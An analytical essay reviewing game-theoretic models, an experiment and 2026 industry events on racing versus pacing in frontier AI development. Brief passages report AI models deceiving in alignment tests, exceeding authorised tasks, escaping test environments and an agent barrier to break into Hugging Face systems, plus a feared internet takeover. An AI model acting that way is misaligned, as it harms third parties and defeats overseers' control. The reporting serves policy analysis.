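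Small leads in the AI race don't seem decisive yet, which favours disclosure. First place on the main benchmarks changed hands several times in 2026 without driving anyone out of the market. That could change if AI starts to speed up its own development and small leads grow. Research on nuclear fission followed this pattern. Physicists in several countries published important results while a weapon seemed remote, and American scientists began to hide theirs around 1940, once it no longer seemed remote.

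Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both sides choose less safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to the present, when several developers train frontier models at the same time.

The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be much worse. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe only a little, both race. If they fear it more, they would rather both pause, but each may still race if it doesn't trust the other to pause. If they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In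 another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less.

Roussel and colleagues took the 15 per cent figure from surveys of AI researchers. It is rough, so the boundaries between these cases are too. More usefully, they point out that states act on the danger they perceive. Two governments that both take the risk seriously may need only a way to trust each other, but a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will keep racing, however great the danger is.

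### Does a third rival make it worse?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding developers usually raises the risk, as the table shows for two and five developers. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each developer knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two developers to about 1 per cent with five, because the most capable of five is rarely weak enough to skimp on safety.

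Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, argues that this exception is closer to the rule. In the model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology both stronger and riskier. If any player goes beyond a critical point, which is unknown in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its strength to the power α divided by the sum of all the players' strengths to the power α. When α is high, a slight edge in strength nearly decides the contest. Players value a catastrophe at −1 and the prize at π, so a player with π = 0.1 fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win.

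A player that restricts itself more than the least restricted player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore adopt the same level of restriction, which depends only on the player who wants the prize most. A lone developer would take no risk, since it would win the prize anyway.

With more than two players, a small increase in strength is less likely to be enough to beat all the others, so there is less to gain from loosening. The cost hardly changes, because "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it. In an example where risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of a catastrophe with N players is

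1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)).

With π = 0.1 and α = 30, this gives a risk of 42 per cent for two players, 39 per cent for three and 32 per cent for five. The decisiveness of the contest (α) matters much more than the number of players. With α = 3, the risk is about 7 per cent for two players and 5 per cent for five.

The formula overstates how much extra rivals help, because it only rules out gains from small steps towards recklessness. With five players, one may still gain from a larger jump. Polborn's general condition for an equilibrium rules out gains from jumps as well, and applying it gives a risk of about 40 per cent with three players and 38 per cent with five, so adding players still reduces the risk, but only slightly. These figures are for the best equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because no player can make the others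 safer by holding back alone.

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The firms have limited resources, and whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. In the model, when more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

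In the model, when there are more than a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it, yet all the firms keep racing. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn the public about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. But a greedy owner might give the same warnings and call for the same rules.

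Whether giving each firm more money and chips makes AI safer also depends on the number of firms. More resources always make AGI arrive sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources switch between increasing and reducing the danger at the same critical number of firms, and UChicago Harris reports that they may improve safety when there are few players. Limiting everyone's chips could therefore make AI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

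The two models disagree because they describe different kinds of competition. In the 2025 model, the only drawback of making a product safer is that it becomes weaker, every player brings a product to market, and only the most dangerous product matters. In the 2026 model, safety uses up scarce resources and the reward goes to whoever is first. Frontier AI has features of both. Several companies sell similar AI systems, as in the 2025 model, but testing uses chips and staff that could be used to build the next system. The scarcity of chips makes the 2026 model more convincing for companies at the frontier, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

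### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race between developers by separating two reasons they hurry. The first is a contest for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, but only at its rivals' expense, so the industry gains nothing from this part of the race. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all of them, but each considers only its own loss.

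The model covers a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers each put 5 per cent of their computing power into safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

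Each developer slows down until one more month of delay would no longer reduce the danger enough to be worth it. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, which is 1.39 for a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.39). Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone, a month of delay costs the industry only r, the rate at which it discounts later profits. For one of N racing developers, the month has to reduce cumulative hazard by

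Nr + κ(N − 1)p,

where p is the prize's share of everything at stake and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, p at a half and κ at 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. For three developers, discounting then contributes 0.25 per cent, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent altogether. That is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

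| | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1 per cent. Cutting research by a factor of about 800 makes the takeoff less than four times as long because, in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months and the pace of research rises only with the square root of computing power.

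Removing the contest alone cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Because the two causes multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the reduction between them. Gan reports the contest's share as 65 per cent, the average of the two orders.

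One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the common rule, which is about a quarter of the benefit. But the common rule is almost a complete pause for nearly six years, which few governments would accept. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version still leaves a 47 per cent risk.

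Extra safety research also reduces the risk, but the developers partly offset the gain. When Gan raises everyone's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 per cent. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it would not slow the race in this model.

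Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how the number of rivals affects risk. A lone developer behaves as it would under a common rule, and the risk is 6 per cent. The risk is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that adding a developer does not by itself add danger. If each developer does add danger, individual developers may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises all the way from one developer to five. Most of the increase comes with the second developer, as it does in Polborn's model. Merging two of five companies would therefore do little for safety. Merging the last two would do a lot, but would leave a single owner.

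### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all voluntarily slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule.

The contest disappears because no developer can get ahead when a discovery reaches all of them at once. The hazard externality also disappears. A developer that speeds up a separate project gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only part of the danger. When findings are shared, the same extra research adds just as much to the common danger but brings the developer's own arrival forward by only a third as much, because all three developers advance together. Each month gained therefore brings three times as much danger as before, which is the trade-off that the industry as a whole faces.

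Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan points out that a delay before release gives the publisher a head start, that developers would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Releasing an open-weight model is different from publishing how to build a better one, and Chinese companies that release their weights are still racing hard.

A more serious objection for anyone worried about bad owners is that the model covers only the danger of losing control of an AI whose aims its developer did not intend. It leaves out criminals and dictators who might use the published findings. Publishing everything could slow the leading companies but also give a malicious owner an easier way to catch up. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which danger is greater, and the model can't be used to compare them.

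### Where the 18 months come from

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to describe a race at full speed. The 50 per cent research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing developers pick exactly that share. The contest's large role follows partly from this procedure, because the contest has to account for whatever speed the other causes don't explain. The prize's share, the discount rate and the growth of computing power are also assumptions, and the productivity of safety research comes from a guess that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent.

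The model takes that race as given and compares it with development under a common rule, which would lengthen it to 69 months. If the race lasts 36 months instead, the common rule lengthens it to 84. The general result holds under most such changes, but the size of the effects varies considerably. With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule (averaged over the two orders), so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

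The fitting fails if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes developers choose a 50 per cent research share. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so getting through it quickly has its own safety benefit. If Gan keeps the original κ instead, developers race even faster and put everything but the safety share into research, and a 9-month takeoff shrinks to 7 months.

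The fitting also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent. Each developer then fears so little for its own business that discounting and the hazard externality push its research share above 50 per cent even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, which is below that threshold. Those surveys don't cover a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general, but somebody who accepts their figures has little reason to blame the prize in particular.

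The common rule in the model maximises what the developers have at stake. It leaves out the lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, which would justify going even more slowly. It also leaves out the benefits that people would miss during a delay, which would justify going faster. For example, a patient who needs a new drug might not want to wait until month 69.

### When owners want different things

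These models mostly give each developer one fixed choice, although real companies watch one another and respond. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) took risks mainly because of their position in the race and what had happened earlier, and less because they liked risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the mere suspicion that a rival will never stop can keep two sensible firms racing until disaster.

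A larger omission in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is the winner's intentions. Its risk figures cover only accidents and loss of control, so the model counts it as a success when a malicious owner takes every precaution and builds an obedient AI, even if that owner then becomes a dictator. Any harm the owner does on purpose would add to the risk in those figures.

Greedy owners fit the models fairly well, since nearly all the models already assume that developers ignore other people's losses. Malicious owners fit badly, because they may fear a catastrophe less than others do, or may want victory far more. Armstrong and colleagues exclude developers that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly account for such differences by letting states vary in how much they mind a disaster. In their model, a careful state chooses less safety against a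 reckless rival than against another careful state.

Differences between owners can also reverse Polborn's result that adding players reduces recklessness. That result holds only if the keenest player stays equally keen, but a larger group is more likely to include a fanatic. Suppose each owner has a one-in-ten chance of wanting victory as much as it fears catastrophe (π = 1), while the others want it a tenth as much. With α = 30, a single such owner roughly doubles the risk, to more than 80 per cent, because everyone else loosens restrictions to keep up. The chance of having at least one is 19 per cent with two owners and 41 per cent with five. The average risk is then about 50 per cent with two owners and 56 per cent with five, so adding rivals increases the danger in this example. The calculation assumes that the owners know one another's wishes, and a hidden fanatic might weaken the others'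 restraint less.

A malicious owner also makes decent ones less careful. If a developer believes that a rival would use powerful AI to seize power, it has good reason to see that rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster, so its enmity is close to 1. In the 2013 model, with two developers, µ = 2 and everyone's capability public, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of a disaster from 23 to 42 per cent. The extra risk could be worth taking if the rival is malicious. But a greedy owner who only wants market share can give the same reason for hurrying, and the public has no easy way to check whether it is true.

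## Can rivals restrain one another?

A developer can slow down for a few months, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when this strategy would lead two companies that care only about profit to slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing, and a firm that matches this speed is pacing. There is no danger while the more capable firm's technology stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the technology gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

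A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. As an invented example, suppose that a year of racing adds 60 percentage points to a firm's profit growth (α = 0.6), a year of racing by its rival subtracts 40 (β = 0.4), and safety advances at half speed (g = 0.5). The table shows the firm's annual profit growth if there is no disaster.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
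|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 10% | −10% |
| Firm races | 40% | 20% |

Racing adds 30 points to a firm's growth whatever the rival does. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, however, each gains only 10 points. Whether the gain is worth the danger depends on the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes when both firms race. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- Below 10 per cent a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger even when both firms race, and they can't sustain pacing.
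- Between 10 and 30 per cent, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does best to race against a rival that will race regardless. Both outcomes are equilibria.
- Above 30 per cent, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but constant racing is not.

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on trust, but not much is needed. Suppose the hazard is 20 per cent a year, the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and the leader is three months ahead and right at the limit of what is safe. In the model, continuing to race is worth 3.3 times the leader's current annual profit. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after six months. Slowing down is then worth 4.5 times annual profit if the follower slows down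 too, and 3.2 times if it keeps racing and the leader has to join it. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the follower will do the same. The leader loses little if its trust is misplaced because it can start racing again, whereas stopping was irreversible in *Racing to Ruin*.

A long lead makes restraint less attractive to the leader. With the same figures, a leader more than about 16 months ahead would rather race forever than let the follower catch up, even if it knew the follower would then pace.

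### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety research favours pacing. If safety advances at 90 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the boundaries in the example fall from 10 and 30 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent, because a firm that keeps to the pace of safety gives up much less growth. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, which favours racing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because the most dangerous years come last.

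Large profits push the other way. If every growth rate in the example were five times as high, the boundaries would be 50 and 150 per cent a year. Restraint is therefore hardest in a boom. Anthropic has told investors of a possible market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Estimates of the danger vary enough to put the industry in any of the three regions. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, as in Gan's model, is an average hazard of about 92 per cent a year, far above both boundaries in the original example. A 10 per cent chance over the same period is about 7 per cent a year, below both. Yet Gan's developers race despite the high risk. One reason is that one laboratory's restraint in Gan's model brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, whereas a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can remove all the danger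 by slowing down.

Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth. A follower with weak safeguards can cause a disaster with a model that is a few months behind the best, but Fudenberg and Koh assume it can't. They also assume that there are only two firms and that both know how far safety has progressed. In practice, developers disagree about that more than about almost anything else.

Firms also keep racing if capabilities are already far beyond what is safe, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to danger.

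In the model, greedy owners can restrain one another if a disaster would be likely enough to end their own profits. But they have no reason to avoid harm that falls entirely on other people. The model also gives little reason to expect that rivals could restrain a malicious owner, who may not mind losing the profits.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Restraint also depends on what each firm can observe. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which each firm keeps a new model hidden for a fixed time before releasing it. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has not, and then races for ever. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the hidden period, and it keeps that lead after its rival finds out.

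The longer the hidden period, the more cheating pays. The next table applies their formula to the same invented firms, with a constant hazard.

| Hazard a year | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 3 months |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 34 months |
| 30% or more | Any length |

OpenAI kept GPT-4 inside the company for about seven months, and Anthropic seems to have kept Mythos for about four. Delays of that length would break an agreement between these firms only if the hazard were close to the lower boundary. Hidden progress is probably a bigger obstacle than the table suggests, though, because the model behind the table assumes that an unreleased AI system brings neither profit nor danger. Companies use unreleased systems for research, and several incidents in 2026 happened during testing. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in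 which models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

This result reverses one from a model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers often took more risk when they could see how close the race was. Developers in that model chose only once, but when firms can respond to one another, the same knowledge helps them catch cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies to report on models before release. This would help only if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

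### A race played for money

Game theory shows what firms would do if they weighed danger against profit correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han examined what people do in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

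Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous stranger. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit of money per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

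However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent risk. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers did not.

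Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task would influence how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent maximum and 56.4 per cent under the 90 per cent maximum. The 10 per cent group, added later, chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, a barely significant difference (p is about 0.049 against each of the other groups).

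The payoffs may explain why the higher maximum made no difference. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 units each with a 60 per cent maximum and only 7 with a 90 per cent maximum. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe needs only one Unsafe round to win the whole prize. That strategy is worth about 103 units under the 60 per cent maximum and 99 under the 90 per cent maximum, so the temptation to get ahead is almost the same in both groups.

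After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants copied their rivals. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a participant would choose it were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it roughly two thirds of the time. Participants who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

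The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, the player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). In a simpler model that left out what both players had just chosen, players who were ahead took slightly more risks. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn that each choice depended on the whole earlier course of the race, so the figures don't show that one choice caused the next.

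Fernández Domingos and Han then built a computer model in which players imitate successful strategies. Always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90 per cent, it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when players choose with a lot of randomness, so it adds only a little support.

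A game between individuals can show whether a mechanism works on people at all. In this experiment, people with no history of rivalry and only a few pounds at stake responded more clearly to each other than to a rise in the danger from 60 to 90 per cent. The managers who run AI companies might well do the same. Copying can also spread restraint, since participants whose rivals chose Safe tended to choose it more often themselves. This supports Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, in which both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.

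We can't tell from the game how strongly companies would react. Boards and lawyers slow down a company's decisions, and companies can talk to their rivals, which the participants could not. Companies can also lose customers and the trust of regulators. On the other hand, players in the game endangered only themselves when they took a risk. A company whose AI harms other people suffers only part of the damage, so it has less reason to be careful than the participants had.

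### Promises to stop

Anthropic made the best-known promise to slow down regardless of what others did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision.

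There is a respectable argument for the change. A rival that knows Anthropic will stop in any case has no reason to stop too, and may even speed up. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep pacing because each expects the other to race if it does. An unconditional promise to stop removes that deterrent. But a greedy owner who found the promise burdensome would make the same change and could offer the same argument. Outsiders could distinguish the two motives by whether the company replaces the promise with a conditional one and keeps it when the condition is met.

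Other safety policies had already covered what a company could do if a rival was careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic kept a similar option open and said it would then press the US government to regulate.

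These clauses closely resemble the behaviour in the experiment, where players answered Unsafe with Unsafe. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't prevent it, because if every developer stays one step above the least careful, the least careful still sets the level for all. In theory the threat could deter a rival that also fears a disaster, but it would have little effect on one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

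### The model that OpenAI held back

In 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

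OpenAI's decision to hold the model back fits poorly with the simplest race models, in which a developer that is level with its rivals cuts safety to get ahead. It doesn't quite fit Fudenberg and Koh's model either, in which the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. OpenAI was at best level with Anthropic at the time.

A better explanation is that much of the danger from a bad model falls on the company that releases it. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a faulty product as well as a hazard. OpenAI had also been embarrassed that summer, when its agents got round a barrier that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Another such incident would have badly hurt OpenAI. The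 experiment's setbacks likewise fall on the player who took the risk.

OpenAI's record earlier in the year was worse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that the company's leaders had dismissed their own staff's safety warnings months before OpenAI's models first broke into other organisations' systems. Basu also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". These events suggest that OpenAI became more careful after seeing the consequences of an accident, which is somewhat reassuring if the first serious accidents do limited damage.

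### A call to slow down together

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Fudenberg and Koh report that the number had passed 1,300 by September. The statement describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, since these did not yet exist.

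Dario Amodei then took up the cause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a large group of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

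1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

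Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows it only a little. That step could still matter a great deal, because evaluators inside a company can reveal its progress sooner. The second step is closer to Gan's common rule, but companies can't easily take it by themselves because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, safety research now advances faster, so pacing requires less sacrifice. But the argument could also justify waiting again next time, because researchers will learn even more from the next generation of models.

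Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. It is encouraging that the heads of competing companies agree, but their statements did not commit them to anything. A company in the middle region would sincerely support joint pacing, but one in the lower region, which would keep racing whatever happened, could voice equally warm support to protect its reputation.

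In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

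The second essay also describes a "race to the top", Amodei's term for how competition could make companies safer. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few of these messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This pressure is probably real, because talented researchers are scarce. It works best on practices that recruits can see and care about, and it doesn't slow a company down.

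Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both. If even the best current practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them is a weak reason to speed up the field. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

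### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop frontier models, and the sixth signatory, Nvidia, sells most of them their chips. According to Mascellino, the accord asks developers to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
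2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text does not rule out later laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

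The accord is a weak way for rivals to restrain one another. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, so signing required little change. A company that breaks the accord faces no fine, and its rivals have not threatened to respond. The four layers also do little about hidden progress, because the reports go to each company's own board and don't help rivals check whether OpenAI or Google is keeping to the accord.

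The auditors might still catch a problem before it causes an accident, which would help even if no company slows down. The companies could also use their regular meetings to negotiate a stronger agreement. But the accord leaves safety to each company, even though the pressure to race comes from what its rivals are doing.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly help the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could protect established firms and their profits. Karpf points out that when Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to go public and recording its second profitable quarter in a row. A slowdown would suit a company in that position. Amodei also invites the suspicion by promising, in the same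 essay, time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

However, the critics want different remedies. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition is driving a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. The remedy for that is a stronger regulator outside the companies. Critics who fear that regulators will end up serving the large companies want less intervention.

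One reply comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader who paces lets the follower catch up and loses its lead for good. Two pacing firms are better off than two racing ones only because they avoid disaster, and they would race if there were no danger. But the model treats development as free, so it can't rule out the motive that the critics have in mind. Real frontier training runs cost more than a billion dollars, and companies that agreed to make fewer of them would save a lot of money even if AI were perfectly safe.

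The details of a rule matter more than the motives of its supporters. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier restricts the leaders first and gives everybody else time to catch up, but audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a big one. Amodei's proposals include both kinds of rule. They would also let states pass stricter laws of their own in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not shield a company from being sued, as Mowshowitz reports with approval. A company seeking protection would have little reason to want either of these features.

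A self-interested proposal can also be a good one. If Anthropic gains from a rule that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, that is a reason to have somebody else write and enforce the rule, but it is little evidence of whether the rule is worth having.

### Waiting for the others

Company leaders' public statements fit the middle region best. They describe a danger large enough to make joint restraint worthwhile, but say that no company can risk restraining itself first. The employees' statement is better evidence of this than the chief executives' endorsements, because researchers who ask to slow their own work have less to gain from sounding responsible.

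Their companies' conduct looks more like racing. Two months after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic again led the main index of model ability, and OpenAI released its new model in the same month. This doesn't prove bad faith, since both companies had probably planned those models long before, and racing while the others race is expected in the middle region.

Mutual restraint would be clear if one developer visibly slowed down and a rival slowed down in response. No event in 2026 fits this description. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had faults, and there is no sign that its competitors delayed anything in response. Until one of them does, a company that wants to slow down can rely only on its rivals' promises to follow. In the example above, a chance of about one in nine that they would keep those promises would be enough to justify slowing down.

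## Does competition for customers restrain greedy owners?

Rivals can restrain a greedy owner without agreeing on anything, by offering customers a better product. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic case. If buyers know how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or buy from somebody else. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to lose, and may face lawsuits or stricter rules. On this view, even a greedy owner has a financial reason to take care.

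Business buyers have a particularly strong reason to demand reliability, because they lose money when a model makes mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a developer that sells several competing firms access to a language model. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency bears the cost of such accidents and can pay for extra safety training. Competition makes the agencies buy more of this training than would maximise their joint profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others.

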